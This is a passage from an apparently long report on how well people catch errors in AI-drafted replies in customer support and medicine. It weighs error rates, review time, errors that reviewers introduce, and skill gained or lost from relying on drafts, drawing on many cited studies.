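
| Drafts with an error | Catch rate | Wrong messages per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20 |
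| 3% | 60% | 12 |
| 3% | 20% | 24 |
| 5% | 33% | 33 |
| 3% | 0% | 30 |

Suppose a company replaces a model that makes errors in 5 percent of drafts with one that makes errors in 3 percent. If agents still catch 60 percent of the faulty drafts, customers receive 12 wrong messages per 1,000 instead of 20. But if they check less carefully and catch only 20 percent, customers receive 24, more than with the old model.

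A better model can leave customers worse off only if reviewers were catching a good share of the errors before and then catch far fewer. Here, the catch rate would have to fall from 60 percent to below a third. If agents caught only a third of errors to begin with, as the doctors in Biro's study did, they would send 33 wrong messages per 1,000 with the old model and 30 with the new one, even if they stopped checking altogether.

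The formula counts every error equally. A newer model may stop misspelling medicines but still miss an unusual illness, so the remaining errors would be more serious and harder to see. The catch rate would then fall even if reviewers tried just as hard.

The total number of errors depends on how many messages the company sends as well as on the error rate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so it makes one and a half times as many harmful decisions as before.

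#### How much less checking is reasonable?

It is sensible to check less when the drafts improve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a model from search theory to work out how much less. The longer a reviewer looks, the less likely they are to miss an error, but each extra second helps less than the one before. A sensible reviewer stops when the harm that further checking would prevent no longer justifies the time it would take.

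Suppose a reviewer takes 30 seconds on average to find an error, and an error takes 50 minutes longer to deal with after the message is sent than before. In Lijo's model, the reviewer should stop looking when 1 percent of messages are still wrong, because 30 seconds is 1 percent of 50 minutes. If 5 percent of drafts contain errors, the reviewer should spend about 48 seconds on each draft and would catch 80 percent of the errors. If 3 percent do, the reviewer should spend about 33 seconds and would catch 67 percent.

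The better model therefore saves reviewers time, but customers receive just as many wrong messages as before. That number falls only when errors become so rare, below 1 percent in this example, that the reviewer should stop checking. It rises if reviewers overestimate the improvement. If they believe that 1.5 percent of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 3 percent, they spend only 12 seconds on each draft and let 20 wrong messages per 1,000 through.

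The model assumes that reviewers care as much about the 50 minutes as about their own time. An agent paid per chat may not, particularly if another agent has to deal with the complaint. Such an agent would check too little even if they knew the exact error rate.

Lijo tested part of the theory on a language model reviewing business briefs. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This shows that a false belief about reliability can cause errors, but a language model with explicit instructions about costs is poor evidence of how tired people behave.

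#### Errors that reviewers introduce

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts. An agent might change a 30-day limit to the 14 days that applied last year, or cut a condition to make a message friendlier. If *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that reviewers fix, and *r* is the share of correct drafts that reviewers make wrong, then the share of sent messages that are wrong is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

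Spoiling even a small share of correct drafts matters, because most drafts are correct. If 3 percent of drafts contain errors and reviewers catch 20 percent of those, they stop six wrong messages per 1,000 drafts. They do more harm than good if they also spoil more than about one in 160 of the 970 correct drafts. If 5 percent contain errors and reviewers catch 60 percent of those, they stop 30 wrong messages, and do more harm than good only if they spoil more than about one in 32 correct drafts.

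Dell'Acqua's recruiters went well past that point, but they had no way to look up the answer. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for customer messages. Measuring it would be useful because a company that counts only the errors its agents catch will overestimate how much the agents contribute.

### Why unedited drafts don't prove carelessness

Agents on Taobao sent most of the drafts they used without changing a word. They may still have read them, since a correct draft needs no edits. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, an ideal reviewer who changes only those sends 95 percent unedited, compared with 100 percent for a reviewer who never reads anything. Over a few dozen drafts, the two reviewers' results could easily look the same.

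A high edit rate can be just as misleading. One agent might check every draft against the order and correct the five in 100 that are wrong, while a colleague rewrites the greeting in 40 of 100 but never opens an order. A manager who looked only at edits would think the colleague was more careful, although all five errors would reach that colleague's customers. Many of the doctors in Biro's study similarly edited an erroneous draft but left the error in.

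Doctors in live trials edit far more than Taobao's agents. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of the ones they used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians at first used 17.5 percent of GPT-4's drafts. Only 2.6 percent of drafts went out with little or no editing. In two other trials, clinicians used 12 and 20 percent.

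These doctors may have been careful, or the drafts may have been unhelpful. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, also in Hu's review, doctors kept the pleasantries and substantially changed the rest. The low usage rates also mean that doctors in live trials wrote many replies without using the erroneous drafts, so those errors could never have reached a patient. Doctors in the simulation had to edit every draft, so their catch rate of a third may be lower than the rate in a clinic, where doctors can ignore drafts.

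A reviewer can avoid a draft's error without noticing it. A doctor who ignores four drafts in five without reading them will avoid about four fifths of the errors, which looks like a catch rate of 80 percent. The catch rate therefore means little without the share of correct drafts the same reviewer rejects. If the two are equal, the reviewer isn't telling good drafts from bad ones.

### From doctors to support agents

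Doctors reviewing patient messages and agents reviewing customer messages do similar work. Both read a message from someone they may not know, compare it with a fluent draft and decide quickly, often with others waiting. Agents probably also trust drafts that read well and overlook errors in them. The figure of two thirds may not hold for agents, however, because their work differs in ways that could raise or lower it.

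*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Agents who review customer messages are usually much less experienced than these radiologists.

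| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures in the last column are in effect catch rates. They more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. New support agents may similarly catch fewer errors than experienced ones, and they also use drafts the most. However, reading a mammogram is difficult, and the experiment involved no generated text.

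Many errors in customer messages are easier to check than whether a child is seriously ill. A doctor has to weigh up symptoms, while an agent can compare a date with the order record. Reviewers seem to do much better when they already know what the text should contain. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors were also so common before the review that anyone checking the notes had good reason to expect them.

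An agent who has spent ten minutes with a customer may be in a similar position, but one who has just opened the chat and relies on the draft to find out what the problem is has nothing to compare it with. The length of the draft probably matters too. Taobao's two-line drafts contain far fewer statements to check than the GPT-4 drafts in the Boston study, which averaged 169 words, but Taobao's agents had seconds to decide.

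Doctors also have a professional duty to their patients, and a mistake can kill someone. A support agent who misses a wrong delivery date risks much less, and has less reason to spend time looking for it. If 5 percent of a company's drafts were wrong and its agents caught errors at the same rate as the inexperienced radiologists, they would send 40 wrong messages per 1,000. At the rate of the people who corrected the speech-recognition notes, they would send about six.

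## Does checking a draft take less time than writing a reply?

Companies usually introduce drafts to save time, but checking them carefully takes time too. In most live trials with doctors and nurses, replying with drafts took about as long as replying without them. Staff typed less when they used a draft, but they had to read it first, and they also read drafts they never used. Drafts save more time in support chats, though some of that saving may come from agents who don't check them.

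### The break-even condition

Suppose the software shows a draft beside every message. An agent takes *r* seconds to read each draft and uses a share *u* of them. Editing a draft takes *e* seconds, and writing a reply from scratch takes *w*. With drafts, the average reply takes *r* + *ue* + (1 − *u*)*w* seconds. This is less than *w* only if

*r* < *u*(*w* − *e*)

The agent spends time reading every draft but saves time only on the ones they use. If writing a reply takes 120 seconds, editing a draft takes 60 and the agent uses 20 percent of drafts, reading each draft must take less than 12 seconds for drafts to save time overall. At about four words a second, the agent can read 48 words in that time. Doubling the usage rate to 40 percent would double the limit to 24 seconds, while halving the editing time would raise it only to 18.

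A better model can raise the usage rate and reduce editing, but it doesn't make people read faster. An agent can lower *r* by rejecting most drafts after the first line, which works if the first line shows whether the rest is useful.

### What happened in live trials

Hospitals can test the condition because their software logs when someone opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Researchers usually count the time before the reply starts as reading and the time after it as writing. Four studies timed staff who had machine-written drafts, mostly from GPT-4:

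- Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 52 doctors in San Diego who volunteered in 2023. A random half got the drafts three weeks before the others, and 70 colleagues worked without them.
- Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, compared five weeks with drafts at Stanford in 2023 with five weeks before. They studied 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists but had no control group.
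- Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024.
- Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the logs of 75 staff in New York from October 2023 to August 2024.

| Study | Comparison | Reading | Writing | Whole reply |
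|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Access or no access | +22% | −6% (could be chance) | Not reported |
| Garcia and colleagues | After or before access | +7 seconds (could be chance) | +5 seconds (could be chance) | +12 seconds (could be chance) |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Draft used or blank reply | +19 seconds | −14 seconds | −4 seconds (could be chance) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Draft used or not | Not reported | Not reported | −24 seconds |

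The San Diego trial has the strongest design. Before they had drafts, doctors in the first group typically took 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to reply. At those speeds, the trial's estimates mean that drafts added about 6 seconds to reading and cut about 4 from writing, though the effect on writing could range from 12 seconds cut to 4 added. The doctors' replies also became 18 percent longer.

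One patient in that trial wrote about knee and elbow pain. The 103-word draft said the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor had to read the whole draft but reused only its opening sentence, which was about the knee. The doctor typed the rest of the reply, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

At Stanford, clinicians used 20 percent of the drafts available when they replied. Before the trial, they took 147 seconds on average to write a reply. At that usage rate, even drafts that needed no editing would save time only if clinicians read each one in less than 29 seconds.

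The Dutch clinicians seem to have used drafts much more, starting 58 percent of their replies from one. But more than half the time they replaced almost all of the draft, so they kept a substantial part of it in only about 25 percent of all replies. Clinicians who started from a draft and discarded most of it spent 100 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started with a blank reply. Those who discarded most of a draft may have had harder messages to answer, but a poor draft can also waste time after someone has decided to use it.

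Heavy editing was common elsewhere too. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 drafts with the messages that 27 Wisconsin doctors sent, counting the character changes. The doctors used 1,327 of the 7,605 drafts. They sent about 15 percent of those with little or no editing and 38 percent with moderate changes. They changed the remaining 47 percent so much that the researchers classed the result as different from the draft. The 2.6 percent mentioned earlier is the share of all 7,605 drafts that were sent with little or no editing.

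Afshar and colleagues did not time the doctors, but rewriting much of a draft probably saves little time. Better instructions for the model reduced the share of drafts that doctors marked with a thumbs-down from 12.0 to 8.2 percent, but usage did not rise. It reached 35.8 percent only after the hospital added 17 nurses and gave staff more training.

### Drafts for messages that need no reply

The New York staff were faster when they used a draft, taking a median of 331 seconds instead of 355, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. However, they chose which drafts to use and may have used them for easier messages. They used only 19.4 percent of the drafts, and the software also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that nobody answered.

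These unused drafts could easily cancel the saving. Out of 1,000 messages, staff would answer about 200 and use a draft for about 39 of them. Saving 24 seconds on each of those 39 would save just under 16 minutes in total. Looking at each of the other 961 drafts for one second would take slightly longer than that.

The logs don't record whether staff read those drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft as well as the patient's message takes about 135 percent longer than reading the message alone. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft would add 27. A hospital could avoid much of this extra reading by having the software write a draft only after someone decides to reply.

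### What the Dartmouth study measured

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians and used 144,000 of them to train the models. They tested drafts on 700 messages, and no clinician edited any of the drafts.

Instead, clinicians had written their own replies to the messages without seeing a draft. A language model then compared each reply with a draft for the same message, looking for sentences the clinician would not have to rewrite. Anything missing from the draft counted as an addition, and anything left over as a deletion. With *M* matches, *A* additions and *D* deletions, the score is

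2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

Suppose the clinician's reply has seven sentences, the draft has 15, and three match. The clinician would have to add four sentences and delete 12. That is 16 edits out of a possible 22, so the score is the remaining 6/22, or 27 percent. The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on which themes to cover, scored 26 percent on 100 partly synthetic messages. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26 percent reduction in the clinician's edits.

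The baseline for that reduction is odd because it includes deleting the whole draft. In the example, the clinician makes 16 edits instead of the 22 needed to delete the draft and write all seven sentences. But a clinician can start with a blank reply and write only the seven sentences, so the score doesn't show that drafts save 26 percent of the work of replying.

It also counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one, and leaves out reading time. If writing a sentence takes 10 seconds and deleting one takes 1, the clinician in the example would need 70 seconds without a draft and 52 with it, plus the time to read 15 sentences. The draft would then save 3 seconds if reading takes 1 second per sentence, but add 27 if it takes 3.

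The score can also make drafts look worse than they are. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the draft scored only 24 percent. Clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same message, and might accept a good sentence they would not have written themselves.

In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, but models without extra guidance did so in only 2 percent. One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux, complained of constant nausea. The draft discussed adjusting her diet, while the clinician asked whether she might be pregnant. A clinician reviewing that draft would still have to think of the question, even though typing it takes only a few seconds.

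Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that doctors may spend longer editing replies than writing them. The study did not measure this, but the team plans to study actual editing time in future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if doctors had to edit less than 30 percent of a draft.

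A draft that needs little editing may still not save the reviewer much time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors changed only about 8 percent of the text in machine-written reports but did not feel they had saved much time, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything.

Drafts from newer systems may need fewer edits. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two hospital-run systems needed less editing than drafts from Epic, a vendor of health-record software. The comparison covered 51 messages and did not test whether these drafts saved time.

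### Why drafts can feel faster than they are

Staff often report that drafts help even when the logs show no time saved. At Stanford, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that 11 of 12 nurses and 20 of 43 doctors and other clinicians thought they could reply more quickly, although staff used only 12 percent of the drafts.

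Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply, even if it takes just as long. Clinicians seem to notice the difference. In a trial by Yan and colleagues that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 72 percent of those surveyed thought drafts could reduce mental effort, but only 41 percent thought drafts could reduce time spent on messages.

The time saved is also easier to notice than the time lost. Someone who answers 20 messages a day might use four drafts and save a minute on each. If they spend 12 seconds reading each of the 20 drafts, they lose those four minutes again, but in amounts too small to remember. One user of a tool that summarises medical records, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, noted that "proofing" was a step they had not needed before. Preparing a patient's chart took about as long as it had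 without the tool.

Some of the time may go into better replies. In the Dutch study, replies that started from a draft averaged 54 words, compared with 34 for the others. Patients may appreciate the extra explanation, which would mean the hospital gets more for the same time, but the study did not include a survey of patients.

Surveys can also exaggerate the benefit. Fewer than half of the Stanford clinicians completed both surveys, and people often like a new tool at first. The pharmacists there were the most enthusiastic group and used 44 percent of drafts, yet they took 54 seconds longer per reply than before. With only eight pharmacists, the increase could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that they became faster. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, 30 primary care doctors reported saving time even though they used fewer drafts as the study went on.

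The logs have flaws too. A doctor who answers the phone mid-reply appears to be writing slowly, and one who clicks to use a draft before checking it appears to be writing while still reading. Garcia and colleagues point out that both perceived and logged time may differ from the time people really spend. Reducing strain is worthwhile either way, but an employer should not cut staff on the assumption that the drafts have also saved hours.

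### Why support chats may be different

Support agents worked faster with drafts in the field studies. They also used drafts more often than most doctors did, following 38 percent of suggestions at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Many customers ask about the same few procedures, so a draft is more likely to fit, and an experienced agent can check a common rule from memory.

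Some evidence from hospitals suggests that checking a draft takes less time than writing a reply. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) followed 323 staff in 13 specialties who had GPT-4 drafts. Support staff saved 23 seconds per message when they used a draft, while clinicians saved only 3. Clinicians used drafts more often, so a high usage rate doesn't guarantee a large saving. Support staff may have saved more time because their messages were easier to draft.

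Drafts save less time on short messages because there is less typing to replace. Suppose a chat reply takes 30 seconds to type and a draft takes 5 seconds to adjust. An agent who uses 40 percent of drafts must read each one in less than 10 seconds to save any time overall. Reading a two-line draft might take 5 seconds, in which case the agent would save an average of 5 seconds per message.

Drafts can also save agents time looking for answers. This may explain why, at the software company, drafts helped most with problems agents had rarely seen. But agents would also look up the answer to check a draft, which could take as long as the search it was meant to save.

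### Saving time by not checking

Suppose the agent in the last example also needs 15 seconds to open the order record before writing a reply, so that a reply from scratch takes 45 seconds. If the agent still opens the record whenever they use a draft, they save the same 5 seconds per message. If they trust the draft and leave the record closed, they save 11 seconds. A company that looked only at speed would judge the second method more than twice as good.

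In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by editing a model's drafts directly or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

Slower work doesn't prove that people are checking, either. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that doctors may have read for longer because they were looking for false statements, but the doctors also had more text to read. To judge whether a time saving is worthwhile, a company needs to know how many errors its agents catch.

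Over 1,000 messages, the agent who doesn't open the order record uses 400 drafts and saves an extra 100 minutes. If 5 percent of those drafts contain an error that the record would have revealed, 20 wrong messages reach customers. Skipping the check therefore saves time only if each wrong message takes less than five minutes to deal with on average, and a single call from an angry customer could easily take that long.

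## Do agents learn from the drafts or lose skill by relying on them?

Agents who read good drafts may learn how an expert would answer, but they get less practice at working out answers themselves, and people build and keep judgement through practice. The best evidence that agents learn from drafts comes from the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, where agents worked faster during outages of the assistant than they had before it was introduced. In other kinds of work, experiments suggest that people learn less when a machine gives them the answers. No published study seems to have measured support agents' unaided skill over several years.

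Agents who have had drafts since their first day may never learn to write replies on their own, and a test of whether agents get worse over time would miss this because they have no earlier skill to lose. Turnover is so high that few agents stay long enough to forget much, so support centres should probably worry more about what newcomers fail to learn. Agents who use drafts may also start to write alike, whether their skill rises or falls.

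### What agents did when the software failed

The software company's assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Normally 30 to 40 percent of chats had no suggestions, but that morning almost all of them had none. If agents had learned from the suggestions rather than only copying them, they should have stayed faster during such outages instead of returning to their old speed.

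Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the vendor's reports to identify the largest outages, then compared the length of chats during those hours with chats from before the agents had the assistant. When the assistant was working, chats became about 10 to 15 percent shorter almost immediately. During outages, agents who had used it for one month were not much faster than before they got it, but agents who had used it for three months were.

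Agents had no suggestions to copy during an outage, so a benefit that appears then and grows with exposure to the assistant looks like learning. The size of the benefit is less certain. Chats during outages were an estimated 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the assistant arrived, a larger reduction than when it was working. Agents are unlikely to be faster without help than with it, so customers probably brought different problems during those hours. The researchers also had no record of which of these chats ended with the problem solved, so they couldn't tell whether agents had learned to fix problems or just to end chats quickly.

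Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month soon became faster during outages too, while those who had often ignored them did not, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying a suggestion, such as pausing to recap the problem, and seeing how the customer reacts.

But agents chose how many suggestions to follow. Those keen to improve might have followed more of them and also learned more from colleagues, while agents who ignored them might already have had good answers and little left to learn. At first, agents with more than a year in the job followed 30 percent of suggestions, compared with 37 percent for those with less than three months. The results therefore don't show that agents would learn more if a manager told them to follow more drafts. To test that, the company would have to randomly vary how many suggestions agents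 saw.

Agents using this assistant also still got plenty of practice writing their own replies, because it offered no suggestions in about a third of chats and they ignored most of the suggestions it did make. They might learn less from software that drafts a full reply to nearly every message, because they could send an answer without trying to think of one. Agents at this company also got little useful coaching from managers, who reviewed a few chats each week and often told them only that they were too slow, without explaining what to do differently.

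### Better English and more similar replies

Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and wrote to American customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to rate their messages from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how much they sounded like a native speaker of American English. Most agents already scored above 4 on both scales, but scores rose after they got the assistant, especially in the Philippines.

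These scores describe the messages agents sent, some of which contained the assistant's sentences, so they don't show that agents got better at writing English without it. The second scale measures conformity as well as skill. Filipino agents often wished customers "a blessed day", which is correct English but unusual in the United States.

The vendor had trained the model on past chats, marking those by top agents so that the model would learn from them. With the assistant, weaker agents' messages became more like those of stronger agents. The similarity between the two groups rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. That is a fairly large change, since even the same agent's messages scored only 0.67 from one month to the next.

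Weaker agents may have absorbed the experts' way of explaining things, or both groups may just have pasted in text from the same model. Comparing what they wrote during outages would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers call the result suggestive, partly because the topics customers raised could also have changed.

### Learning from software without drafts

Agents can also learn from software that never writes for them. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025) studied about 150 call-centre agents at a European financial company. Trainers had previously picked three calls per agent to discuss in regular one-to-one sessions. In 2023, the trainers of two of the five teams began receiving a software analysis of every call, including its topic, how the agent communicated and how long the customer was on hold. The agents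 had no access to the software.

The agents' calls became about a minute, or 9 to 10 percent, shorter. Calls shortened by 17 percent for newer agents, who put customers on hold less often to look for answers, and by 7 percent for longer-serving agents, who used fewer filler words. Customers were slightly more satisfied, though the evidence for that is weak.

These gains are better evidence of the agents' own ability than fluency scores, because the agents chose their own words. They may also have tried harder because they knew the trainer could see data on all their calls. Only two teams were in the programme, so something else about them could have contributed. Still, the saving is close to what the software company's agents achieved with suggestions, and the financial company's agents achieved it without giving up any practice.

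### Do experienced people lose skills?

The best-known evidence of skill erosion comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

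The doctors may have become used to relying on the software to look for growths. But the study was not randomized, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. If the doctors had become less skilled, one would expect the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths to fall, but neither clearly did.

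In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with the software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

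| Doctors | Unaided, before | With the software | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had the software. Some of the gain seems to have lasted, but three doctors who had found relatively few growths at the start did hardly any procedures in the last phase. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, almost no lasting gain remained. They found no clear loss among the experienced doctors, and their estimate makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely.

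Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors still had the software for some procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people go back to working alone. If so, the Polish doctors had got into the habit of looking less carefully but had not lost the skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

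An agent who normally has drafts and loses them for an hour is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. When the software company's agents lost their drafts, they were no slower than before they had the assistant. But spotting a growth depends on constant visual attention, while answering a customer depends more on knowing what to ask and where to look.

### Do beginners miss out on learning?

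An experiment from the fellowship programme of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more relevant to newcomers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

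The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27. The paper calls this a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of the available points. The AI group was not clearly faster either, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions for the model. All 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by having to work out what had gone wrong.

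How people used the model seemed to affect how much they learned. Twelve of them relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged 24 to 39 percent. Another twelve asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves, and their groups averaged 65 to 86 percent. Each group had only two to seven people, who had chosen their own approach, so the exact scores mean little. Retyping the model's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to learning, so an agent who retypes a draft may not learn any more than one who clicks to insert it.

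Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in a larger group. In one experiment, 585 people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent.

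Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The people without the model had just practised on 11 problems, while many of the others had not, and some may have lost patience when their help was taken away. Both experiments show what people miss when they skip practice, which is different from losing an established skill. Shen and Tamkin's programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks and had no job that required Trio. But they were told to work as fast as possible, a pressure much like that on an agent whose bonus depends on chats per hour.

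These results seem to contradict those from the software company, where the agents who followed the most suggestions improved the most during outages. This may be because an agent who sends a suggestion soon sees whether the customer understands it, while a programmer who pastes in working code learns only that it works. The studies also measured different things. Agents could learn phrases and steps that settle common problems faster without understanding why they work. If so, a quiz on rare problems might show the same gap found among the programmers.

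### What is known about support staff and writers

A study of support agents would provide better evidence than these comparisons. In *AI-Assisted Service Work*, Jia and Shan (2025) proposed a six-month experiment with 300 customer service workers given full, partial or no assistance, but they reported no results. Ni and colleagues leave the question of long-term learning on Taobao to future research.

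Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and others in which people used generative AI for workplace writing tasks such as a performance review or a welcoming email. The participants' work was better while they had help, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. This suggests they learned little from the AI's text, but not that they became worse writers.

Longer studies in other fields have not settled the matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice website from 2018 to 2025. Those whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of programmers linked to elite competitions. Struggling programmers may have turned to AI more, so AI did not necessarily cause the slower progress. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they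 could not do parts of their job without AI. One said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." These comments show a loss of confidence, but the recruiters may be wrong about what they can do.

A company's usual figures record what agents achieve with drafts, so they can't be used to tell whether agents are learning or losing skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which predictions based on people's results with AI overestimated how well they did without it. To measure unaided skill, a company could hide the drafts for a small random share of messages and have experienced staff grade the replies without knowing who wrote them. If it also randomly chose which new agents started with drafts, it could compare the two groups' unaided replies after six months and after a year.

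### Why a reviewer needs to know how to write the reply

Agents who can't answer a customer themselves can still check a refund in the draft against the order record. But they can't notice what the draft leaves out unless they have some idea of what a good reply would contain.

Suppose a customer with a monthly coffee subscription writes that they are moving house on Friday. The draft correctly confirms the new address and wishes them luck with the move, but it doesn't mention that the warehouse packs orders a week ahead, so the next bag will go to the old address unless someone stops it. An agent who has handled many address changes knows this, but one who has only approved drafts about them may never have learned it, particularly if the earlier drafts left it out too.

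The programmers' results point the same way. People who had help did worst at finding faults, which is what a reviewer has to do. Experience also helped the radiologists in the mammogram experiment resist wrong suggestions, although even the most experienced accepted many of them.

A company can't assume that its highest-rated agents are its best reviewers. On Taobao, the best-rated agents were barely more selective than the lowest-rated about drafts that addressed the wrong problem, and Ni and colleagues found no evidence that top agents are better at detecting the software's errors. Customer ratings may reflect friendliness more than knowledge, and all these agents were fairly new, so the comparison doesn't show what years of experience would add.

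Poor review could also lead to worse review, because an agent who misses the packing date learns of the mistake only if the customer complains and the complaint reaches that agent. A newcomer who writes a bad reply without a draft may not hear about it either, but has at least had to think about what happens when someone moves.

### Fewer expert replies to learn from

The model also depends on skilled agents for good examples to learn from. At the software company, top agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as weaker agents did, even though the quality of the top agents' chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if the best agents accept adequate suggestions instead of writing something better, later versions of the model will have fewer good examples.

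Relying on drafts matters most when a problem is new. When a tax rule changes, a skilled agent may try several explanations before finding one that customers understand, and the company can train the model on that chat. If the agent instead sends the model's first draft and the customer seems satisfied, the company may label the chat a success and train the next model on it, treating the model's own text as an expert's work.

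The researchers found no sign of this. Agents who got later versions of the assistant gained as much in their first month as those who got earlier ones. But the study covered only the first months of use, when the training data still contained many chats that people had written alone. A company can also collect expert knowledge directly by asking skilled agents to write procedures or model answers, though it would have to give them time to do so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether workers should also be paid for the data they provide.

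### Which skills are still worth keeping?

Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research that found that people who follow satellite navigation learn less about their surroundings than people who use a map. Most drivers accept that. Support agents may likewise have little reason to remember the standard greeting or where to find each help article. Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* thought that AI might let them develop other skills, such as creativity.

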